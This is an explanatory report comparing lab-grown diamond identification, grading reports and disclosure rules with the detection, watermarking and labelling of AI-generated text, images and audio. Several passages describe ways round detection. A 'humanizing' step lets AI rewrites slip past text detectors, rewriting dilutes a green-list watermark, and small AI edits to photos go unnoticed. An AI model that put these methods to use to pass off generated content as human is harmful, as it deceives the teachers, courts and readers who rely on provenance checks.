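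Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to test them on new models. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models caught more than 85% of the new model's rewrites in 18 of 20 cases. But a detector trained on Meta's three earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although the same approach had caught 99% for the model before it. The two worst failures occurred where a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model, solved the problem of missed AI rewrites but flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts.

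Light AI editing can make human writing look artificial to detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports no false alarms on original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI had lightly edited human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of them and GPTZero 38 to 49%, depending on the period. Those flags count as errors if the rules allow AI editing. In the same study, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that had gone through a further step meant to make them sound human. A student who uses a chatbot to fix grammar may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has it write the whole essay and then disguises the result.

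### A limit on every text detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues asked how well any possible detector could perform. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random AI text as more likely to be AI-generated than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The answer depends on how much human and AI writing overlap. Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest possible difference between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts that fall into any one group. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A detector's flags pick out one such group. If it flags a share *x* of human texts, it can therefore flag at most *x* + TV of AI texts. Averaging that ceiling over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 1, and capping it at 1, gives the limit:

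AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing. If a teacher can tolerate only 1% false alarms, no detector could catch more than 11% of AI texts at a TV of 0.1.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text to shrink as language models got better at imitating people. The formula can also be used to calculate a minimum TV from a detector's results. A detector can catch 97% of AI texts with almost no false alarms only if TV is about 0.97 or more, so the fully AI-generated texts in Desai's test were still very different from the human ones. This is probably because training on ratings seems to give chatbots a recognizable style.

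Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that if AI and human writing differ even slightly, a detector can get as close to perfect as desired, given enough text. Suppose 30% of an AI's sentences contain a hedge such as "perhaps," compared with 20% of people's, and the sentences are otherwise alike. For a single sentence, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and counting hedges gives an AUROC of 0.55. If the sentences are independent, the AUROC rises to about 0.70 for ten sentences, 0.95 for a hundred and 0.99 for two hundred.

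This also explains why short texts are hard to classify, since a three-sentence exam answer or a product review falls far short of two hundred sentences. Sentences in the same essay aren't independent either, so a long essay contains less evidence than its length suggests. The theorem proves that a good detector exists for two fixed distributions, but it doesn't show how to build one. The distributions change with every new model and every instruction to "write less formally," and nobody can measure the total variation distance between them directly. The theorem compares human writing in general with AI writing in general, so it offers little protection to a person whose style resembles a chatbot's.

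### Images

Estimates of how well people recognize AI-generated images range from chance to about 85%, largely because researchers choose different pictures. The largest study, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), used data from a Microsoft online quiz. More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments, and 62% were correct. According to PC Gamer, the AI images came from older generators, such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.

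Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people using Midjourney images chosen for their difficulty, and they scored 54%. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that 1,664 people classified 85.2% of portraits correctly, but two-thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-generated, so calling every face artificial would have scored about 67%. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by about six percentage points per decade of age.

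Accuracy also varies widely from picture to picture. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs, but accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. Accuracy depends on the generator as well. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people the kind of photograph that turns up in small legal disputes, such as a dented car or spoiled food. Overall accuracy was 64.8%, but on images from the two strongest generators, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max, it was 48.5% and 51.0%, no better than chance.

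Image detectors look for patterns too faint for people to notice. Many generators compute a small version of the image and then enlarge it. This step, called upsampling, leaves regular relationships between neighboring pixels that a camera doesn't produce. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) cites early work in which a classifier trained on a single generator could recognize images from others because they shared this step. It also describes the common mistake of training a detector on a collection in which the photographs and AI images were compressed differently. The detector may learn to recognize the compression instead. It then scores very well on that collection but fails on pictures from the internet.

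A detector that works well on images from old generators can also fail on images from new ones. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that the detector B-Free was 98.9% accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 1.3 but 72.1% accurate on those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The decline varies by generator, and B-Free still scored 92.9% on Google's Nano Banana Pro. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that another detector, PGC, missed 61.1% of GPT-Image-2's pictures of textures. Detectors also do worse on distorted images. In *REALIS* (2026), off-the-shelf detectors fell from an AUROC of 0.72 on clean images to 0.54 on distorted ones.

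Images that have circulated online often combine these problems. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images from news reports, fact-checks and social media posts, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. On average, ten specialized visual detectors caught 27.6% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs. One detector that had averaged 95% on eight other collections scored 61% on this one, with AI images and photographs weighted equally.

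General-purpose AI models did better. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% with 1.6% false alarms. These models can use knowledge of the world as well as pixels. Kimi K3, for example, flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived that wildfire.

Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted the result as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. Nearly all of the image still comes from the camera in such cases, so traces of generation appear only in a small area. Most detectors missed edits like these, even when they correctly accepted the original photograph.

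Some models avoid false alarms by accepting almost every image as real. Tan and colleagues gave their legal images to four general-purpose models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the models called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A court that relied on them would miss almost all forgeries from that generator.

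### Voices

People do somewhat better with voices, and all three voice estimates in Ramos's review were above chance. The largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used an online game in which 1,768 people judged 35,532 clips from 138 speech systems and from real speakers. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which a fraudster can easily use.

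In the 2026 game, listeners correctly identified real speech 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7% in a similar study in 2021. Müller and Choong conclude that people have begun to distrust genuine recordings. That is plausible, but the game took its real clips from different collections than the 2021 study did, which may explain some of the drop.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, and judged correctly whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a small sample of 22 listeners got only 37.5% of scam-call recordings right, which is worse than guessing.

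Many speech generators first work out which frequencies should sound at each moment and then build a sound wave to match. The second step can leave slight irregularities, often at high frequencies, and voice detectors learn to recognize them. Compression and background noise can wipe them out. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) suggests this as the reason a leading commercial detector did so unevenly. Its error rate was below 0.1% on two clean test sets and 15.14% on a Mandarin set with heavy distortion. (These are equal error rates, measured at the setting where false alarms and missed synthetics are equally common.)

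Detection can be excellent on clean material. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a company's report on its own product, lists three errors in 4,524 files on an outside leaderboard, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a share of synthetic files missed that rounded to zero. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time in their game, but 83.7% of the time on the family of generators that build speech much as a chatbot builds text.

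Fake audio from the internet has been much harder to detect. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a test on recordings that circulated in 2024, where the AUROC of leading research detectors fell by about half, enough to bring a near-perfect score close to chance.

### False accusations

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about a large share of the essays it flags. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays with a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 100 essays are AI-written, the detector catches 95 of them and also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so 9 of 104 flags are wrong. If only 10 are AI-written, the same detector catches 9 or 10 of them and also flags about 10 human essays, so about half of the flags are wrong.

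| Share of essays written by AI | False-alarm rate | AI essays caught | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |

The last row uses the rate at which Pangram flagged untouched human abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test. At that rate there are almost no false accusations, as long as the essays are untouched and resemble the texts in the test.

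Schools can lose that advantage by how they read the results. GPTZero and Pangram also return a "mixed" verdict, and GPTZero gives a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed and low-confidence verdicts as AI use. Repeated testing adds to the risk. An honest applicant who submits five essays, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has nearly a 5% chance of at least one.

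AI-text detectors have wrongly flagged people writing in a second language more often than others. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers and found that, on average, they flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Those detectors relied heavily on predictable wording, which is also typical of writers with a limited vocabulary. The best current detectors have far lower error rates overall, but the rate for one group can still be higher than the average.

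A flag can have serious consequences before anyone checks it. In 2026 a track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review. Nakajima and Mizuno don't report that any of these decisions were wrong. A false-alarm rate of 0.02% would produce, on average, less than one mistake among roughly 970 purely human papers. Authors who had only polished their English with a chatbot may have faced a much larger risk, depending on where the organizers set the threshold.

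Accusations can also spread in public without a reliable test behind them. In May 2026 critics accused a contender for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked the chatbot Claude whether AI had written it, and many people ridiculed the magazine for this. The accusation didn't hold up, and the story won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was only a few months early, since the newest models can tell whether AI wrote a text.

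### Why doubtful cases stay doubtful

Some of the diamond trade's experience applies to media. An imperfect test can still be useful, and on unaltered text the best detectors compare well with gem instruments. DiamondView's operators wrongly declared about one mined stone in 250 to be grown, while Pangram flagged one human abstract in 5,000 as AI-generated. Detectors also need regular retesting. Nakajima and Mizuno want journals to retest theirs whenever a new language model comes out, much as the ASSURE program tests instruments on stones that include grown ones not yet on the market.

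The traces that identify a grown diamond are by-products of making it, and growers gain nothing by reproducing the nitrogen clusters of a mined stone. But developers train generative models directly on human writing, photographs and recordings, which reduces the differences between the output and those examples. Further training may remove any regular difference that a detector can measure, even if nobody intends to deceive. The distinctive style of chatbots has lasted so far, but researchers are already looking for ways to reduce it, and a company could decide that its customers prefer a less recognizable one.

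Diamond laboratories can also give a referred stone a second test that measures a different property, but a second text detector has only the same words to examine. Desai and colleagues found that different models' explanations for their verdicts mostly cited the same evidence, so agreement between models adds less support than it seems to.

When detectors disagree about whether an article is AI-generated, no laboratory can settle the matter by examining the text more closely, unless the AI's maker has added a watermark. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labeled AI-generated and half human. The detectors disagreed about 118 articles, and Pangram labeled 108 of those AI-generated while GPTZero labeled them human.

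An investigator can sometimes prove that an image was edited by finding the original photograph. Yu and colleagues labelled their collection using such originals, creators' admissions and published investigations, and did not use an AI detector to select the images. The equivalent evidence for a suspect essay is an earlier draft, the file's editing history or a conversation with the student. Checking any of these takes far longer than the four seconds needed to screen a diamond.

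## Grading reports, inscriptions and disclosure rules for diamonds

A buyer in a jewelry shop can't repeat a laboratory's tests, so the diamond trade relies on a written report of the results, a number engraved on the stone that identifies its report, and rules about the words a seller may use. All of this depends on the report belonging to the stone being sold, and forgers have attached genuine reports to the wrong diamonds.

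### From a test to a report

A manufacturer, dealer or jeweler sends the stone to a grading laboratory and pays a fee. The laboratory determines the stone's origin with tests such as infrared spectroscopy and fluorescence imaging, then grades its carat weight, color, clarity and cut, known as the "4Cs." Color runs from D, for colorless, to Z, for light yellow or brown. Clarity has 11 grades and depends mainly on inclusions, which are small crystals, fractures and other flaws inside the stone. A technician then engraves the report number with a laser on the girdle, the narrow band around the widest part of the stone. A jeweler can read the number with a magnifier, and anyone can enter it on the laboratory's website to see the report.

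For lab-grown diamonds, the engraving also includes the words "LABORATORY-GROWN." When GIA (2020) introduced detailed reports for these stones, the fuller version had a diagram of the inclusions, which can help identify the stone later. A cheaper version for stones under 2 carats omitted the diagram.

According to GIA's *Quality assessment for D-to-Z laboratory-grown diamonds* (2025), GIA currently charges $15 per carat to assess lab-grown diamonds, with a minimum of $15. It charges $5 for a stone that falls short of the lowest category, which gets no assessment. GIA does not accept stones under 0.15 carats.

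The seller usually pays for the grading report that the buyer relies on. A seller gains from a better grade and can send the next batch to a more generous laboratory. Color and clarity are partly matters of judgment, so a laboratory can be slightly lenient without anyone proving it wrong. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) leaves grading largely to the trade. In 2018 it declined to revise its guidance on grading because it saw no evidence that buyers needed a change.

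A laboratory has much less room to be lenient about origin, because a competitor can test the same stone years later and expose the mistake. GIA is also a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders to gain from lenient grading. Its fees still give it a small incentive to be lenient, because it charges $15 for a one-carat lab-grown stone that qualifies and $5 for one that doesn't.

### GIA's changing policy on grown stones

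GIA began issuing reports for lab-grown diamonds in 2006, according to National Jeweler's *GIA Reverting to More General Terminology for Lab-Grown Diamonds* (2025), or in 2007, according to GIA. In these reports, GIA called the stones "synthetic" and described them only in broad terms. It labeled stones that would have received a D, E or F color grade "colorless" and used four clarity groups instead of the usual 11 grades. Tom Moses, the head of GIA's laboratory, explained in 2016 that lab-grown diamonds would never have the same range of color and clarity as mined ones.

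In 2019, after the FTC had stopped recommending the word "synthetic," GIA renamed the document "Laboratory-Grown Diamond Report." It printed the standard grading scales on the report for reference but still gave only broad grades. The International Gemological Institute (IGI), which had found the undisclosed parcel in 2012, was already giving grown stones detailed grades.

GIA followed in 2020, citing the growing acceptance of lab-grown diamonds. It charged the same fees as for mined stones because the grading took the same work. In 2025, GIA's president at the time, Susan Jacques, told JCK that it still graded fewer than 5% of the lab-grown diamonds on sale, and that at current prices certification "doesn't really make sense any longer."

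On October 1, 2025, GIA replaced detailed grades for lab-grown diamonds with two categories. "Premium" requires D color, a clarity of VVS ("very, very slightly included") or better, and excellent polish and symmetry. Round stones also need an excellent cut. "Standard" extends down to J color and VS ("very slightly included") clarity, with slightly lower requirements for finish. A nearly perfect stone of E color therefore gets the same description as a J stone with more visible flaws, although a jeweler would price mined stones with those grades very differently.

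GIA's reason was that the detailed grades no longer distinguished one lab-grown stone from another. Since 2022, 95% of the lab-grown diamonds it received had been colorless, and 98% had a clarity of VS1 or higher. Those figures cover only the stones clients chose to send to GIA, a small part of the market, but Moses said more than 95% of all lab-grown stones entering the market fell into a similarly narrow range.

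The Natural Diamond Council, which promotes mined stones, was the first to announce GIA's decision and praised it as a step in separating mined and lab-grown diamonds. Amish Shah, head of the lab-grown company ALTR, saw it as "repositioning after failing to dominate market share" by an industry trying to keep mined diamonds distinct.

The narrow range of quality is a good reason to use fewer categories, but not to rename them, since GIA could have gone on describing most grown stones as colorless with high clarity. Its president in 2025, Pritesh Patel, said that GIA would no longer apply terms created for natural diamonds to "a manufactured product." GIA also said the new terms would help consumers understand the difference in origin, but consumers could already find the origin in the report's title and the engraving. The new terms make it harder to compare a grown stone with a mined one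 grade by grade, which supports Shah's reading.

*What to Call a Diamond*, from India's gem and jewelry export council (GJEPC), reports that the Belgian laboratory HRD Antwerp announced it would stop certifying lab-grown diamonds from 2026. If growers respond by selling more stones without reports, more lab-grown diamonds will also circulate without an engraving.

### Real numbers on the wrong stones

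Anyone with a suitable laser can engrave any number on any diamond. GIA's *Laboratory procedures detect attempted fraud* (2021) describes a lab-grown diamond of 1.51212 carats that arrived with the report for a mined diamond of 1.50362 carats and was engraved with that report's number. The two stones differed in weight by 1.7 milligrams. The lab-grown stone had a better color grade, D rather than E, but a poorer cut.

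A few months later GIA's Antwerp laboratory received a much closer match. GIA's *Procedures detect counterfeit inscriptions* (2021) gives the measurements of both stones.

| | Mined stone in the report | Grown stone with its number |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3.078 carats | 3.075 carats |
| Diameter | 9.33–9.38 mm | 9.39–9.41 mm |
| Depth | 5.74 mm | 5.76 mm |
| Color | G | H |
| Clarity | Internally Flawless | VVS2 |
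| Diamond type | Ia | II |

The two weights differ by 0.6 milligrams. A jeweler who looked up the number would have found a genuine report for a mined diamond, and a quick check of the stone's weight and size would have seemed to confirm the match.

The client had asked for an update, in which GIA re-examines a stone and issues a new report. Staff quickly saw under the microscope that the engraving was a forgery. The color and clarity were each slightly lower than in the report, and the stone contained tiny points and needles, although the original had been internally flawless. Infrared testing confirmed that this was a different stone, because the mined stone GIA examined in 2018 had so much nitrogen that the signal overloaded the detector, while the new one had hardly any. Photoluminescence then showed a strong silicon line, and DiamondView images showed the layers of a CVD crystal whose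 growth had stopped and restarted.

The forger could copy everything on the report because a report is written for buyers. A cutter can match a published weight and diameter, and a dealer with enough lab-grown stones can find one with nearly the right color and clarity. But the report doesn't include the original stone's infrared spectrum, which no colorless lab-grown stone could have matched anyway. GIA's unpublished measurements were therefore better evidence of identity than the details on the report.

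Comparing a stone with its grading record can also expose frauds that a test of origin would miss. GIA's Dubai laboratory received four stones whose inscribed report numbers had the wrong typeface or position. The diamonds originally graded under those numbers were all type Ia, but the substitutes were type II. Two substitutes were lab-grown. The other two were mined diamonds that had been heated under high pressure to improve their color, so a test of origin would correctly have classed them as natural. GIA has also found forged numbers on moissanite imitations.

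When GIA finds a forged number, it engraves a row of Xs over it, adds a new number and issues an accurate report. It marks a lab-grown diamond "LABORATORY-GROWN" and a treated mined diamond "TREATED COLOR." Depending on the case, it may notify the client, the police or the public.

In January 2024, GIA (2024) announced a same-day service to check that a stone matches the report whose number it carries. Other organizations had begun to find forged GIA numbers too, and a slow examination is of little use to a dealer who must decide on an offer the same day. The announcement also gave an estimate of about 10,000 HPHT presses in China and almost 7,000 CVD reactors in India. These figures, together with planned expansion, suggest how many stones a forger can choose from. GIA also has a device, Match iD, that compares a stone's engraving with the report in its database.

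Looking up a report number online shows that a laboratory once gave that number to a diamond it examined, but only comparing the stone with the laboratory's record can show that it is the same diamond. A stone without a "LABORATORY-GROWN" inscription may still be lab-grown, because a cutter can polish the inscription off. Nobody knows how many forged numbers are in circulation, because GIA sees only the stones that people send back, and buyers who trust the number have little reason to do that.

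### What American sellers have to disclose

The FTC enforces a general law against deceptive business practices. A statement or omission breaks that law if it matters to the purchase and would mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC's jewelry guides explain how it applies this test to jewelry and aren't meant to be stricter than the law.

From 1956 the FTC's guides defined a diamond as a "natural mineral" made essentially of crystallized carbon. Rapaport's *Lab-Grown Diamonds Are Diamonds, Says FTC* explains that mined stones were the only diamonds on the market when the FTC first used that definition. In 2018 the FTC removed "natural" because lab-grown stones have essentially the same properties as mined ones. It kept "mineral," although geologists usually reserve that word for substances formed in nature.

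Sellers still had to disclose a stone's origin. Under the guides (Federal Register, 2018), a seller who uses a gem's name for a grown stone must put "laboratory-grown," "laboratory-created," the manufacturer's name plus "-created" or an equivalent phrase immediately before the gem's name. The added words must be as conspicuous as the name. The guides cover manufacturers and suppliers as well as shops, so a grower who sells to a dealer must also disclose the origin.

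The new definition of "diamond" covers both mined and lab-grown stones, but Rapaport's *Language Lessons* points out that sellers may use the word on its own only for mined ones. An article in National Jeweler later argued that the trade had greatly exaggerated the definition's importance, since sellers still had to state clearly that a grown stone was man-made.

The rules on "real" are harder to follow. The guides advise against calling any artificially produced product "real," "genuine" or "natural," so a grower shouldn't advertise "real diamonds" without further explanation. But an FTC attorney told JCK that using "real" or "natural" to imply that a lab-grown diamond "isn't an actual diamond" would probably also be deceptive, so a mining company shouldn't use the words that way about a grower's stones.

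The FTC also removed "synthetic" from its suggested terms because consumers were likely to misunderstand it, but it did not ban the word. In a passage that National Jeweler quotes, the FTC said the evidence didn't show that the term was always deceptive. It added that a seller would deceive buyers by using the term to imply that a competitor's lab-grown stone was not an actual diamond. Sellers may use "cultured" if they also make clear that the stone wasn't mined.

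Some growers wanted the list to include "created," "grown" and "foundry." The FTC declined because nobody had studied how consumers understood those words, according to JCK's *FTC Issues New Guides for Jewelry Industry*. Sellers could still use them where the context prevented any misunderstanding.

### "Real," "synthetic" and plain "diamond"

Mined-diamond sellers objected that the FTC had defined the product by its chemistry alone. JCK reported that Martin Rapaport, whose company publishes diamond prices, said the new definition left out scarcity and value. Jean-Marc Lieberherr, who led an association of mining companies, argued in an interview with The National that some buyers would pay close to the price of a mined stone for a lab-grown one they could not resell. He also said that lab-grown and mined diamonds are not identical, because laboratories can tell them apart.

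Rapaport's *A Defining Moment for Lab-Grown Diamonds* quotes Gaetano Cavalieri, president of the World Jewellery Confederation (CIBJO), as saying that equating lab-grown and natural diamonds was like treating a forged Rembrandt as an original because both are paintings. The comparison works for a lab-grown stone passed off as mined, but not for one sold as "laboratory-grown." The offense in a forgery is the false claim about who painted it, and an honest grower makes no false claim about the stone's origin.

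Lab-grown diamonds are chemically diamonds, and growers can fairly complain that many people take "synthetic" to mean an imitation such as cubic zirconia. The FTC accepted that both mined and manufactured stones are diamonds, but its guides still advise against calling a manufactured stone "real." Some of the growers' supporters overstate their case. Rakic's *A Diamond Is…Grown in a Lab* argues that campaigns presenting mined stones as superior may mislead consumers, and describes the FTC as having found the two kinds "equally real."

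The international standards had settled on a compromise that accepted "laboratory-grown" and "laboratory-created" as synonyms for "synthetic". Jean-Pierre Chalain, vice president of CIBJO's diamond commission, recounts in the commission's report *The language of the diamond trade* that a European workshop introduced the two synonyms in 2009, over the firm objections of 11 of the 48 experts who voted. CIBJO accepted all three terms in 2010. ISO 18323, an international standard, included them in 2015, and the standards body reconfirmed it in 2020 and 2025.

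In the same report, Udi Sheintal, the commission's president, called for a return to "synthetic" alone. He argued that grown diamonds come from factories, not laboratories, and that jewelers already speak of synthetic rubies and emeralds. He is right about the factories, but his objection to "grown" is weaker because scientists use that word for any crystal that gets larger, whether in a press or in the mantle. Members of CIBJO's committee on lab-grown diamonds replied that consumers had come to know the term "laboratory-grown" over 15 years and that dropping it would confuse them.

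CIBJO backed the term "synthetic" for lab-grown diamonds at its congress on September 7, 2026 (Jeffay, 2026, *CIBJO Backs 'Synthetic' Terminology for Lab Growns*). The world federation of diamond exchanges had voted unanimously for the same word in July. In October the Diamond Producers Council, a group of lab-grown advocates, rejected CIBJO's recommendation as "biased and deceptive" (Dybis, 2026, *Diamond Producers Council Calls CIBJO's "Synthetic" Mandate "Biased and Deceptive"*).

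National rules also conflict. Jeffay (2026), in *London Diamond Bourse Favors Synthetic Terminology*, describes the French and Russian rules. France requires the term "synthetic" and forbids "grown" and "created," and in 2023 its economy ministry rejected a request to allow "laboratory-created." Russia introduced similar rules on September 1, 2026.

| Where | Accepted name for a grown stone | Force |
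|---|---|---|
| United States | "Laboratory-grown," "laboratory-created" or an equivalent; "synthetic" permitted but not suggested | Guidance on a binding law |
| France | "Synthetic" only | Binding |
| Russia | "Synthetic" only; sellers may not use the Russian word for a polished diamond | Binding |
| ISO 18323 | "Synthetic," "laboratory-grown" or "laboratory-created" | Voluntary |
| CIBJO, since September 2026 | "Synthetic" | Voluntary |

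A company that sells the same ring in New York and Paris therefore needs two descriptions. CIBJO's own rulebook for diamonds relies on ISO 18323, which still allows the terms that CIBJO now rejects.

Russia also requires sellers to give the weight of lab-grown stones in grams and forbids them to use the quality grades of mined ones. An association of African diamond-producing countries adopted much the same position in May 2026. These measures go beyond disclosure, because a shopper who reads "synthetic, 0.2 grams" learns the stone's origin from the first word, and the weight in grams only makes the stone harder to compare with a one-carat mined diamond. Sheintal argues that the 4Cs should be kept for mined stones because the grades signal rarity and make mass-produced stones seem rare. But a color grade such as D, which means colorless, describes a stone's color regardless of how common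 the stone is.

### Enforcement

The best-documented American action came in March 2019, when FTC staff sent warning letters to eight jewelry companies about their online advertisements. One letter went to Ada Diamonds, which had described some diamonds in an Instagram post as "cultured" and others as "lab grown." Readers could easily have concluded that the cultured diamonds were mined. The company had also relied on hashtags such as #labgrowndiamonds, which the staff did not accept as clear disclosure.

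The FTC (2019) also wrote to Diamond Foundry, which had advertised "above-ground real diamonds." The staff said that neither this phrase nor the company's name made it clear that the stones were laboratory-created. Other pages of the website explained this, but a customer looking at a single ring could easily miss them. A third company, Agape Diamonds, sold imitations under a web address that suggested lab-grown stones.

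The letters imposed no fines and gave the companies about two weeks to describe the changes they planned. The companies could still face a penalty of up to $42,530 per violation, which applies to sellers who knowingly repeat a practice that the FTC has already ruled deceptive. The staff cited rulings from the 1960s on products such as simulated diamonds and pearls.

In Europe, the mined-diamond trade has brought some of the complaints about how sellers describe lab-grown stones. In May 2026 Britain's advertising regulator ruled against two retailers that had presented lab-grown stones as diamonds without adequate explanation. The London Diamond Bourse and the Natural Diamond Council helped bring one of the cases. In 2004 a longtime CIBJO officer persuaded a Munich court to stop a distributor from selling lab-grown stones as "cultured diamonds." According to Jeweller Magazine, the judges relied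 on CIBJO's definitions, so a voluntary standard can influence a court's ruling.

All these cases concerned public advertisements. But when a supplier mixes small lab-grown diamonds (melee) into a parcel of mined ones, the invoice looks the same as an accurate one, and a regulator has no case until someone tests the stones.

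## Watermarks and compulsory labels for AI-generated content

A laboratory engraves a finished diamond, but an AI developer can add a watermark while the model is still generating the text or image. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that this changes the developer's relationship with whoever checks the output. An AI detector relies on differences from human work that developers tend to remove as they improve their models, whereas a watermark detector checks only for a signal the developer added deliberately.

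### Hiding a signal in the choice of words

A text watermark replaces some of the randomness in a chatbot's choice of words with a secret pattern. In the best-known scheme, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), the program uses a secret key and the previous word (strictly, the previous token, which may be only part of a word) to divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" one. It then makes every green word slightly more likely and picks as usual. The lists change at every step, so "carats" may be green after "two" and red after "three," and a reader doesn't see the same words favored throughout.

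Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words. Let γ be the green share of the vocabulary. A person who has never seen the lists should land on green words about that often, which makes γT of them in a text of T words. The detector measures how far the actual count, g, exceeds this figure, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the watermark raises the share of green words to 65%. A 200-word text then has 130 green words instead of the 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 4.2, and fewer than 2 in every 100,000 texts written by people would have at least that many green words. A 20-word text has 13 green words instead of 10, so z is only 1.3, and about 13% of texts written by people would have at least that many.

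With these numbers, z is 0.3√T, so a detector that requires a z of 4 needs about 180 words. If someone rewrites the text until its green share falls to 57.5%, halfway back to chance, the detector needs about 710 words. Rewriting is especially damaging in this scheme because each changed word also changes the lists for the next word.

Watermarking's main advantage over the AI detectors described earlier is that its false-alarm rate follows from the randomness of the key, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it from a sample of human essays. A student writing in a second language is no more likely to use green words than a novelist. The calculation assumes that the words are independent. Repeated phrases would break that assumption, so a careful detector counts each repeated word pair once.

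A watermark also works only when the model can choose among several acceptable outputs. A question about the capital of France has practically one acceptable answer, so the program can't favor green words without getting it wrong. Susser and colleagues note that computer code leaves fewer choices than a story does, so the same system will usually mark code more weakly. Images and sound leave far more choices than code or stories.

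### SynthID, and marks in images and sound

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described the text version of SynthID, Google's family of watermarks, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The program draws candidate words from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, rather than favoring a green list. In each round, a secret function scores the candidates, and the higher-scoring word of each pair advances. The detector recomputes the scores and checks whether the text's words score higher than expected by chance. Google can set up the tournament so that, averaged over all possible keys, every word keeps the probability the model gave it. In a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated marked and unmarked answers almost identically.

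For images, SynthID uses two neural networks that Google trains together. One makes tiny changes to pixels throughout the finished picture, and the other learns to recover this signal after the picture is cropped, compressed or similarly altered. Other schemes mark the image earlier. Tree-Ring (Wen et al., 2023) hides a pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from, and its detector runs the process backward to estimate that noise. For audio, SynthID converts the sound into a spectrogram (a picture of which frequencies sound at each moment), marks it and converts it back into sound.

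Google marks the text, images, audio and video that its own models produce. Its 2025 paper *SynthID-Image* reports more than ten billion marked images and video frames. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies Google works with on transparency.

Text watermarks have had less commercial success. OpenAI reportedly decided against one for ChatGPT in 2024, and Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, cite the possible loss of users as one of the reasons. If only one company watermarks its text, some of its customers have a reason to switch to a competitor. This is a good argument for a law that binds every company at once. OpenAI has since signed a European code that calls for text watermarks.

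### Who can check for a mark

Anyone with a magnifier can read a diamond's inscription, but reading a watermark requires the right software and usually a secret key. Each company therefore tends to run a detector for its own output. Since late 2025, anyone has been able to upload an image to Google's Gemini app and ask whether it carries a SynthID mark. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) describes a research demo that helps people check whether Meta AI made an image. If either tool finds nothing, another company's generator may still have made the image.

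The European code mentioned above is meant to fix this. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires signatories to offer a detector for every kind of mark they use, generally free of charge. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027. They could, for example, share a detector or embed a public "signpost" in each file that indicates which company's detector to use.

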